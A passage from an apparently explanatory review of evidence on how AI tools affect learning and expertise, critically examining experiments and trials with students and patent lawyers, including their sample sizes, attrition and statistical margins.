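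The groups may also have become less comparable when the researchers dropped students with incomplete answers. This removed 8 of the 37 who had to make the set requests and 4 of the 37 who could ask anything. If the five steps bored some students into giving up, those who stayed were probably more diligent. The paper describes the review time as equal across groups but also reports that time spent varied, so longer study could explain part of the gain.

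It is also unclear what the set requests changed. Hou and colleagues based them on a theory that people learn by selecting, organizing and connecting ideas for themselves. But a student who asks for the three most important points, in order, leaves the selecting and organizing to the AI. The students may simply have received better study notes than they would have thought to ask for. Researchers could test this by adding a fourth group that reads the chatbot's replies without asking for them, similar to the people Lira and colleagues gave a finished cover letter to read.

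In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested guidance where students had more at stake, in a compulsory econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. He built an assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of course materials and made it available to every student. Before the midterm, he sent a random third of students three emails introducing the assistant and encouraging them to use it. Before the final exam, he sent a new random half three emails about how to use it. He advised them to work through problems step by step, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told them to check the answers.

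The emails about how to use the assistant raised final-exam grades by 0.22 SD (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41) among the 289 students in the analysis. The share who passed the exam rose from 65% to about 77%. Business students, whose exam had two parts, did better on questions that required written working but showed no detectable change on multiple-choice questions. Midterm grades were 0.05 SD higher with the earlier emails, which only encouraged use, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

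Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. That may be right, but the difference between the midterm and final-exam effects is not statistically significant. The interval for the midterm effect runs from about −0.17 to +0.28 SD, which includes the final-exam effect. The final exam also mattered more to students. Better evidence for his conclusion is that both sets of emails increased use of the assistant by similar amounts, about 11 percentage points and 1.2 extra uses per student. If extra use alone had raised the final-exam grades, the midterm grades should have risen too.

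The guidance probably did more than switch some students from asking for answers to asking for hints. The share of students who reported using the assistant largely as a tutor rose by only 10 percentage points. If the whole gain had come from those students, each would have had to improve by about 2 SD, which is implausible. Many others may have changed their habits slightly, or the emails may have prompted students to do more practice questions. The survey is a rough guide at best, since 62% of students not sent the guidance reported using the assistant as a tutor, but only 49% said they had used it.

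About a third of those students also reported seeing the guidance, often because classmates had passed it on. The 0.22 SD figure therefore underestimates the effect of the guidance on students who saw it only because of the emails. Gallegos estimates that effect at 0.39 SD.

A larger laboratory experiment found no such benefit. Franco and colleagues, whose work Contractor and Reyes summarize, gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could only browse the web, another could also use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and a short written guide to using it for learning. The students then took a 15-question exam and were paid for correct answers. Compared with the browsing group, students with ChatGPT but no guide scored 0.04 SD higher, and those with the guide scored 0.12 SD lower. Neither difference was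 statistically significant.

If the three groups were about the same size, the comparison between guided and unguided students is accurate to within roughly 0.2 SD, so a gain from guidance as large as the one in Chile is unlikely here. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions, and advice on what to ask a chatbot does not replace practice at recalling words and grammar. The Chilean students had days to try the advice before an important exam, and their emails included ways to generate more practice. Either difference could explain the different results, but nobody has tested them against each other.

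### Adding work that the AI does not do

Another way to change how people use AI is to give them something to do alongside it. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues did this in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* with 14- and 15-year-olds at seven schools in England. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, every pupil had a chatbot running GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For the other, a random half took notes without the chatbot, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, the pupils took a surprise test.

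The table shows how much better the 344 pupils in the analysis did than when they had used the chatbot alone.

| | Notes and chatbot | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts from the passage | +0.13 SD | +0.44 SD |
| Understanding and drawing inferences | +0.14 SD | +0.38 SD |
| Writing down everything they could recall | −0.02 SD | +0.21 SD |

Pupils who took notes while using the chatbot did slightly better than with the chatbot alone, although both gains only just reached statistical significance. Taking notes without the chatbot had a much larger benefit, and the difference was significant for both facts and understanding. Kreijkes and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, because different pupils did each kind of note-taking and one task may have affected the next. Still, adding the chatbot to note-taking seems to have reduced how much pupils learned.

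One possible reason is that pupils had to divide the same few minutes between two activities. When they also took notes, they sent the chatbot about six messages instead of nine. Their notes were about as long as those of pupils who only took notes, but any text pasted from the chatbot would count towards that length. Pupils spent about a minute longer on the passage when they took notes, and adjusting for this did not change the results.

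No group simply read the passages, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot helped or harmed learning compared with reading alone. Pupils were poor judges of what had worked. Among those who tried the chatbot and notes separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they thought the chatbot had helped them learn more.

### Changing when help is available

Teachers often suggest attempting a task alone before using AI. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a version of this advice with 334 university students in Berlin. The students studied two extracts from a microeconomics textbook for an exam that paid for correct answers. Some had only the textbook, while others also had an AI tutor based on the readings, either from the start or after ten minutes of reading alone.

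Contractor and Reyes report that students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the textbook. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher, which was not statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two tutor groups matters more, because one effect can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different. Fischer and colleagues compared these two groups directly and found that students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those with delayed access, a significant difference.

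This counts against a simple rule that less AI means more learning. The students were reading for an exam and had no essay or worksheet to hand in, so they had little to delegate. Under Contractor and Reyes's model of delegation, AI should help most in that situation. The difference in how much students could delegate may also explain why starting without AI looked better in the experiment on timed essays, where the chatbot could write the text.

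However, students who had to wait began by reading alone and also had the tutor for less time. To find out which difference mattered, researchers could add a group that has the tutor only for the first part of the session.

Researchers can also vary who decides when students get help. Poulidis and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, compared two versions of an AI coach in a 12-week chess training programme. Both gave tips automatically at key moments, and one also let students ask for help whenever they liked. Because everyone got the automatic tips, the design isolates the effect of being able to ask for more. The programme also lasted long enough for students to develop habits, unlike a single chatbot session.

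### Making people notice what they hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left full answers available and tried to influence how often people asked for them. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. The analysis covers 704 adults in Britain, who practised ten fraction problems and then tried six new ones alone.

Some participants saw a short AI-written comment after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Others received ten points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth any money.

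| | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with effort-based points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

AI alone caused no significant harm. But the difference of 3 percentage points is about 0.1 SD, with a margin of error of more than 0.2 SD, so the result is compatible with the loss of about 0.2 SD that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment. Any harm could have been smaller because Maier and colleagues told people in advance that they would take the test without AI, and because fewer than 40% of those with AI alone ever asked for a full answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% reported using the AI mainly to get answers. Having to ask explicitly for a full answer may have put some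 people off.

Feedback reduced requests for full answers and raised test scores. Across the groups with AI, people who got feedback had about 1.5 times the odds of solving a test problem, a gain of roughly 5 percentage points. The evidence for this gain is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues had planned in advance to test only for an improvement, and that test was significant (p = 0.03), but the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 2.33 times the odds, which just includes no effect. People with feedback also did no better than people who had practised without AI, so the feedback at most prevented a loss.

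The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of taking one full answer after another. It barely changed how many people asked for at least one full answer. But after taking one, people without feedback took the next answer too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The feedback may also have helped people learn regardless of AI, by prompting them to check their understanding. A group that practised without AI but received similar feedback would show whether it did.

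The points made people less likely to use the assistant at all, but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers. They did not improve test scores either, and the estimated effect was in the direction of harm. The drop in use is surprising because people lost no points for asking for guidance. Some may have avoided the assistant to be safe, and so missed useful explanations as well as answers. Real money or grades might have had a stronger effect.

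Maier and colleagues also found that people who asked for full answers more often did much worse on the test. Each 10-percentage-point increase in such requests was associated with 32% lower odds of solving a test problem, after adjusting for how confident people had felt beforehand. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers in the earlier fractions experiment. People who struggle with fractions have more reason to ask for the answer, and a single question about confidence is unlikely to fully capture how much they struggle.

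### When another chatbot is one tab away

An AI tutor that withholds answers, such as the GPT-4 tutor in the Turkish classes or the Iris tutor in Munich, can't stop unsupervised students from pasting the problem into another chatbot. In Gallegos's course, 95% of the students who were not sent the guidance used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar tool for studying.

With the restriction, getting an answer then takes a few seconds longer. That may deter someone only mildly tempted, as the explicit requests in Maier and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. It will do little to deter a student with an assignment due in an hour, who gains just as much from delegating it as before. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, who would then have the most reason to leave.

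Students who switch chatbots can make a restricted tutor look better than it is. Its message logs contain their thoughtful questions but not the answers they got elsewhere. The students who keep using the tutor are probably those who already wanted to learn, so comparing them with everyone else reintroduces self-selection. Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the effect of access to the tutor and, as Gallegos did, asking students about other tools.

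Feedback that leaves the answers available gives people less reason to switch to another chatbot, but it works only within the assistant that provides it. Written advice works with any chatbot, so Gallegos's students could have applied his advice to every tool they used. But it depends entirely on students' willingness to follow it when a full answer would be quicker.

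## Running a trial through a school term or university course

In a one-hour experiment, researchers control which tools people use and how long they study. Over a school term, students can open other chatbots at home, skip classes or change how they revise, and teachers can change how they teach. These choices are part of how AI affects learning in practice, so longer trials answer a more useful question, but their results are harder to interpret. Students in the comparison group can usually use ChatGPT whenever they like, so a trial of an AI tutor often measures the effect of adding one more AI tool rather than the effect of having AI at all.

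### A study assistant that few students opened

The University of Maryland developed its own AI study assistant. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost asked for a study of its effects before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the resulting trial, which covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025.

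The assistant ran on GPT-4o and, before replying, looked up relevant passages in materials the instructor had chosen. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would add the assistant to the course website. Students did not have to use it.

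*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reported that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD when sections of the same course were compared. Across all the courses, the estimate was −0.29 SD, with weaker evidence (p < 0.10). The abstract gave only the larger figure. Homework scores did not improve, unlike in most experiments where students practiced with AI.

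Students with access also used the course website less. In comparisons between sections of the same course, they were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD). Their recorded participation, which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. Students may have viewed fewer pages because they asked the assistant for information such as deadlines, but that would not explain the drop in participation, since the assistant could not take quizzes or submit assignments for them.

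About 74% of students' requests sought information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Liu, Sweet and colleagues point out that these categories do not show whether students were offloading their thinking, since a student who asks for an explanation may be trying hard to understand the material.

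Hardly anyone used the assistant, which is the main reason to doubt that it caused the worse results. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that, by the paper's own figures, only about 15% of students with access opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. Only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of term, so the trial provides almost no evidence about a tutor that withholds answers.

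Dividing the effect of access by the share of students who used the assistant gives the implied effect of use. For grades, this is −0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about −1.9 SD, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3%. For participation, it is about −6 SD. A few questions to a chatbot could not have effects that large. Bartanen, an education professor, concludes that one could reasonably dismiss the findings because they lack face validity.

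This calculation is invalid if access also affected students who never used the assistant. A link to an official chatbot on the course page could have made students feel that using AI was acceptable, leading them to use ChatGPT more for their coursework. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a blog post by L O L G O P (2026), offers this explanation and reports that grades were lower even among students who never used the assistant. But those grades could also be lower because the instructors who happened to get the assistant marked more strictly, which is a serious possibility with so few instructors.

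### Why 30 instructors matter more than 2,379 students

Students in a section share an instructor, who sets the assignments and marks the work. The effective sample size therefore depends on ρ, the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors, as in the earlier formula for randomized classes. The Maryland trial averaged 79 students per instructor. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the number of students would be divided by about 16.7 (1 + 78.3 × 0.2). The table shows how adding students or instructors would change the result.

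| | Students | Instructors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 2,379 | 30 | 143 |
| Twice as many students per instructor | 4,758 | 30 | 146 |
| Twice as many instructors | 4,758 | 60 | 286 |

Doubling the number of students per instructor would barely improve precision, because the extra students would share the same 30 instructors. With an effective sample of 143, the margin of error is about ±0.33 SD, so a grade difference of 0.29 SD could be chance. If the researchers had been able to randomize 2,379 students individually, the margin would have been ±0.08 SD, and the same difference would have been very unlikely to be chance.

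Comparing sections of the same course helps by removing differences between subjects, such as English and biology, but differences between instructors remain. It also leaves fewer instructors to compare, so the result depends on a small number of people even though it looks more precise.

*Does AI Change How Students Learn?* reports an experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which Rojas taught two sections of the same economics course, banning AI in the morning section and allowing it, with training, in the afternoon one. The AI section did no better on exams, which UMass Amherst describes as pencil-and-paper tests without notes or technology. The shared instructor and unaided exams are strengths. But each group had only one section, the fewest possible, so the experiment can't separate any effect of AI from other differences between the sections. For example, different kinds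 of students may choose morning classes.

### Whether final grades measure learning

Even a precise estimate of the effect on final grades would not precisely measure the effect on learning, because grades can include homework that students did with ChatGPT and marks for participation. If quizzes and discussion posts counted towards grades in the Maryland courses, students who skipped them would have lost marks even if they understood the material as well as those who completed them.

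Instructors also knew whether their section had the assistant, and could have changed their assignments or moved some activities off the course website because of it. Such changes would especially affect recorded participation, since students can complete only the online quizzes their instructor sets. Marking to a fixed distribution of grades can instead hide a real effect, because a whole section could learn less without its average grade falling.

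Giving all sections the same supervised exam, marked by someone who did not know which sections had the assistant, would avoid most of these problems. The Turkish mathematics experiment used outside graders and an exam without devices, so its smaller loss is better evidence about learning than Maryland's loss in grades.

The Maryland instructors also volunteered, after the university advertised for them in *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. Random assignment among volunteers gives a fair comparison, but instructors who volunteer may introduce an AI tool more enthusiastically than their colleagues would.

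*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports a smaller trial of a similar assistant, based on course materials, in an introductory marketing course. The trial found no significant difference in academic performance, interest or confidence, and how often students used the tutor was unrelated to these outcomes. The two trials give little reason to expect a course chatbot to raise grades, and the Maryland trial's evidence that one lowers them is weak.

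### Building lessons around the AI

Schools can get students to use an AI tool by making it part of a lesson. In Sierra Leone, teachers did this with Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini chatbot that asks students questions instead of giving them solutions. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools, with 1,763 students aged 13 or over. Fab AI, a partner organization, led the evaluation.

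Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks. In those periods, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs sharing one device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classrooms had their usual lessons. The Gemini sessions replaced normal lessons, so both groups had the same number of mathematics periods.

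The outside organization Oxford MeasurEd wrote, administered and scored the tests at the beginning and end. Half of the questions covered topics from the eight weeks, and the rest covered broader material. After adjustment for students' initial scores, classrooms with Gemini scored 0.258 SD higher at the end (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

The size of that gain depends somewhat on whether the analysis adjusts for initial scores. Adjusting makes sense because the Gemini classrooms started about 0.17 SD behind, and it also makes the result more precise. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The main analysis covers 1,423 students who took both tests. The Gemini group kept 93.3% of its students and the other group 90.7%. This difference was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for students' characteristics, although the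 trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists attrition as unrelated to treatment. Attrition is unlikely to explain the result, because the extra 2.6% of students would have had to score roughly 9 SD above their classmates to produce the whole gain.

Google and Fab AI also estimate that students who completed at least 12 hours with Gemini gained 0.38 SD. This is roughly the effect of access divided by the 69% of students who reached 12 hours. This calculation assumes that students who did fewer than 12 hours, even those who did 11, gained nothing. If those students benefited too, 0.38 SD is too high.

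The gain was also uneven. Compared with students in the same grade without Gemini, eighth-graders with it scored about 0.35 SD higher and seventh-graders with it scored about 0.08 SD lower. Only 16 of the classrooms were in seventh grade, so the small loss is uncertain, but there is no sign that the lessons helped seventh-graders. Students who started with better mathematics scores generally gained more. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the lessons therefore widened existing gaps, contrary to their aims.

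According to the report, the average gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that students there typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. In this trial, students in the classrooms without Gemini made almost no measurable progress over the term (0.01 SD, with a standard error of 0.09). The AI lessons therefore had little ordinary learning to displace, as was true for the people who practised cover letters alone for four minutes. The same lessons might add less, or do harm, in schools where students already learn a lot from their usual teaching.

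The trial cannot separate Gemini's effect from that of the lessons around it. In the Gemini classrooms, teachers prepared questions in advance and students worked in pairs on new devices. Teachers in both groups had attended the same training, but only those in the Gemini group put it into practice. Google and Fab AI describe the intervention as a combination of teaching structure, teachers, classmates and AI. A comparison group with the same lesson plan and devices but a good non-AI exercise program would help show how much Gemini contributed.

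Conversations in which students mainly sought solutions from Gemini accounted for 25% of messages in the first week, but averaged 5% over the whole trial. Google's own model classified the conversations, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The students' accounts allowed only Guided Learning and a teacher was in the room, so the setting was much more controlled than homework.

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, found a similar gain in Nigeria, where first-year senior secondary students spent six weeks learning English with Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4. Scores rose by 0.31 SD on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain of 0.23 SD on the English questions is more relevant, because students would learn about chatbots simply by using one.

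Extra teaching time, rather than the chatbot, could explain much of that gain. Jaiyeola reports in *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks* that the students attended 12 English sessions after school. According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, teachers gave them guidance and additional prompts and led a short reflection at the end of each session. The result is still useful to a school deciding whether to run the whole programme, but it doesn't show whether adding Copilot to existing lessons would help.

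### When students can ignore the tutor

In a much longer trial in the United States, practice remained compulsory but students could choose whether to use the AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already had short remedial sessions scheduled every day. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo offers hints and questions but not answers. The other grades continued with their usual mix of worksheets, teaching and other software.

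The new sessions raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation raised scores by 0.14 SD. These gains are modest, but the programme cost only about $15 per student a year.

The AI tutor probably contributed little to the gains. Although 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised. Students messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Non-randomized studies of Khan Academy without AI suggest similar gains per hour of practice. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test results can be explained without the tutor, although they can't rule out that it contributed.

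Khan Academy later redesigned its website so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice. This may increase use, but automatic messages are not the same as students asking about something they don't understand.

Comparing frequent users with everyone else would make such a tutor look better. For example, Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied another mathematics tutor, Goblins, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona during the 2025–26 school year. Barshay reports that the half of students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

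The Goblins study was not randomized. Teachers decided which students would use the program, and some students were more willing than others to keep practising. Matching students on their earlier scores removes some of these differences, but not those in motivation that develop during the year. The study is better evidence that students will use a tutor that can talk and draw than that the tutor improves their mathematics. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomized trial.

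### Following Chinese students as they started using AI

No randomized trial has yet shown what happens when teenagers use AI for homework for several years. Researchers have instead followed students who started using AI on their own. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) tracked 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months in an observational study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*.

After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished it 30% faster. Their scores on monthly exams without AI fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, but the full loss took about two years to appear. If these estimates are right, a trial lasting one term would miss part of the harm.

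The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much students' scores changed after they began using AI with how much other students' scores changed over the same months. An invented example shows how it works:

| | Exam score in June | Exam score in December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in September | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Had not started by December | 66 | 64 | −2 |
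| **Estimated effect of AI** | | | **−10** |

The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount. In the example, this means that the first group's scores would also have fallen by 2 points. The groups can start with different scores, and the December exam can be harder, since that would affect both groups.

That assumption could easily fail. A student who loses interest in school, gets a new phone or falls behind in class might start using AI for homework and also do worse on exams. Researchers would then blame AI for a decline that had another cause. They can check whether future AI users' scores were already falling, but this would miss any change in the month the students started. Students also reported their own starting dates, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*.

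Some findings make a purely accidental pattern less likely. AI use jumped around the releases of two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2024 and January 2025, so many students probably started because a good free tool had appeared, not because of a crisis in their own lives. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because students who care less about learning might also choose to use AI for longer.

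The two-year result is less certain than the six-month one. The Decoder reports that AI use was near zero at the start of the 30 months, so only the few students who adopted AI very early could have used it for two years by the end, and those students may have been unusual. Students also normally take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not compare a student's scores on it before and after the student started using AI, and had to rely more on comparisons between different students.

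About 80% of AI users rushed their homework, and the exam losses were concentrated among them. Their high homework scores suggest that they were handing the work to AI. The users who worked as long as non-users had no better scores beforehand than other users, but they chose to keep working when they no longer had to, so telling the others to spend longer would not necessarily make them learn like these students.

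The estimated loss shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, and it also shrank among a fixed group of early users. Students may have learned to use AI better, or teachers may have adapted. Over the same period the share of students using AI rose to about 80%, which left fewer non-users for comparison and made them less typical.

### Comparing problems instead of students

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the study of ALEKS records, was not a randomized experiment either, but its method does not require knowing who used AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues compared word problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. They found that study time and later supervised scores fell on word problems relative to graph problems.

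This comparison accounts well for anything that affects both kinds of problem equally, such as weaker students arriving at college after the pandemic. Before ChatGPT's release, high-school and college students were becoming slightly slower on word problems relative to graphs, so the later fall does not continue an earlier trend.

On unsupervised placement tests, students' response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after the release, but on supervised tests they did not change. If the drop had come from students reading word problems faster, it should have appeared on the supervised tests too.

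ALEKS normally chooses questions to suit each student's level, so a change in the students could change the questions they see. The researchers therefore analysed only questions that the program had picked without regard to level, about one in 30, which left 6,698 answers on supervised tests. To check the result, they randomly relabelled which problems counted as easy to paste 1,000 times, keeping problems of similar difficulty together. Fewer than 3% of these relabellings produced a result as extreme as the real one.

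Something that affected only word problems could still bias the comparison. If students' reading had declined after 2022, they would have got more word problems wrong without getting worse at graphs. This could explain part of the fall on supervised tests, but not the sharp rise in word-problem scores on unsupervised ones. Colleges might also have started supervising different students once chatbots made cheating easy. Choosing questions at random would not correct for that if the newly supervised students were especially weak at word problems.

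News coverage has made the loss look larger than the main estimate. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that correct answers on supervised word problems fell from about 80% to 60%, and calls this a 25% reduction in the odds. But 80% correct means odds of 4 to 1, and a 25% reduction gives 3 to 1, or 75% correct. A fall to 60% would reduce the odds by more than 60%. The published estimate of a 25% reduction, which accounts for the particular questions and for changes affecting both kinds of problem, therefore implies a loss of about 5 percentage points for a student who would otherwise have got 80% right.

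## Testing lawyers, doctors and other working professionals

Experiments with students mostly test whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. Working professionals already have skills to lose, so experiments with them can also test for deskilling. These experiments are expensive and usually small. Lawyers and doctors charge a lot for their time, and no standard exam measures how well they do their jobs, so researchers often need other experts to judge the work.

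### Patent lawyers over three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind, which followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which are the sentences that define what the patent protects. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that will hold up in court.

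Park (2026) describes the design in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean-language summary of the paper. The researchers randomly assigned 90 lawyers to have an AI writing tool and 43 to work without it. They randomized separately for the more and less experienced lawyers at each firm, so that the AI and non-AI groups would have a similar mix of experience.

The tool was InFlow, which Google had not yet released. It could rewrite a sentence, insert new text, comment on a draft and search for inconsistencies. Lawyers given InFlow could use it in their daily work and also received training materials and prompts for patent drafting. The other lawyers kept their usual legal software. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and these materials.

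After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of an application from a fictional inventor's notes and drawings. Only the AI group could use InFlow for this. At 90 days, everyone also redlined, or corrected, an AI-written draft that contained many errors of substance and style. They did this without AI.

Some of these errors are single words. If a draft about a folding chair calls an aluminium hinge "essential", a competitor selling the same chair with a steel hinge could argue that the patent does not cover it. A good reviewer would delete the word and present aluminium as one option. The lawyers also had to write five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses.

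Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for enforceability, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and how broadly the claims were worded. The two graders often disagreed (their marks correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59), which makes real effects harder to detect but does not bias the comparison towards either group.

| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished, with and without AI access | Effect of access |
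|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft, day 10 | AI group | 70 and 35 | +0.34 SD |
| Writing a draft, day 90 | AI group | 67 and 31 | +0.38 SD |
| Correcting a draft, day 90 | Nobody | 62 and 29 | +0.32 SD |

The AI group therefore also did better on the unaided task, which is the opposite of deskilling. But the gain depended on experience. Seniors (lawyers with at least seven years in practice) who had used AI scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko add that AI access produced more strong scores and more weak scores among juniors.

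Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Lichtenberg (2026), who interviewed him for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, reports that Autor thinks only lawyers who already had a good mental model of the work could use AI to improve their skills. This is plausible, because someone who knows why the word "essential" is dangerous can learn from an AI's good suggestions and reject the bad ones, while a beginner may accept the bad ones too. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and it provided very little evidence about juniors.

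### How little 24 junior lawyers can show

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the unaided task. According to Park, 24 of them were juniors, and only seven of the juniors had worked without AI. A rough margin of error for each comparison is 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of lawyers in the two groups.

| | With AI access | Without | Difference on the unaided task | Rough 95% margin |
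|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62 | 29 | +0.32 SD | ±0.4 SD |
| Seniors | 45 | 22 | +0.45 SD | ±0.5 SD |
| Juniors | 17 | 7 | about 0 | ±0.9 SD |

These margins assume equally spread scores and ignore any statistical adjustments, which could narrow them. Even so, the result for junior lawyers is compatible with a very large loss, a very large gain or no effect, so "no average gain" does not mean that AI failed to help them learn.

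The claim that AI widens the skill gap depends on the finding that seniors gained about 0.45 SD more than juniors. The margin of error on that difference is roughly ±1 SD, so chance could easily have produced it. To measure the effect on juniors to within 0.3 SD, the study would have needed about 170 juniors, split evenly between the groups.

The wider spread among juniors is also uncertain, because seven scores are too few to show how much junior lawyers' scores normally vary. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from about two-thirds of the observed one to more than twice as large. The spread matters because if AI helped some juniors and held others back, an average effect near zero would hide both.

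The evidence about senior lawyers is better. The rough interval for the effect on their skill runs from about zero to a gain of nearly 1 SD, so a large loss over three months is unlikely. A gain is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

Dropouts probably don't explain the result, although they could have affected it. Similar shares of the AI group (about 31%) and the control group (about 33%) did not finish the unaided task, but different kinds of lawyers may have left each group. A correction task at the start would have helped to check this. In the experiment's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) planned to have lawyers correct drafts in both rounds, but they did so only at 90 days. Without an earlier score, the results show how the groups compared at the end, but not whether individual lawyers improved, stayed the same or got worse.

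The seniors' advantage could also come from how the two tasks were scheduled. At 90 days, the lawyers had four hours in total to write one draft and correct another. If InFlow made the writing quicker or less tiring, the AI group had more time or energy left for the correcting, which they did without AI. Giving each task its own time limit, or holding the tasks on different days, would remove this problem.

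### Google's part in the study

Google supplied the tool, ran the experiment and paid its direct costs. Lichtenberg reports that Autor's six co-authors were Google employees and that Autor, an MIT economist, was a visiting fellow at the company. All 11 firms had done patent work for Google. The researchers wrote in the registration that they made the AI group twice as large as the control group partly because of Google's "product user acquisition goals".

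That choice reduced precision only slightly, and several features of the design limit Google's ability to influence the result. The graders came from an outside firm and did not know who had used AI. The researchers preregistered graded quality as the main outcome. They also published a finding about junior lawyers that does little to promote the product.

The researchers still had room to make choices in the analysis. The public plan distinguishes junior from expert lawyers but does not say how many years of experience separate them. Park reports that the seven-year cutoff came from Google's lawyers, who described it as customary in the industry. The cutoff may well be customary, but with only 24 juniors, moving it by a year or two could noticeably change their average. The researchers had also planned for up to 350 participants, which would have made the comparison of the two groups much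 more informative.

The firms chose which lawyers to nominate. Nordqvist (2026) also points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the experiment tested a custom tool. An ordinary chatbot, without the prompts and training, might teach lawyers less.

### Law students who kept their notes

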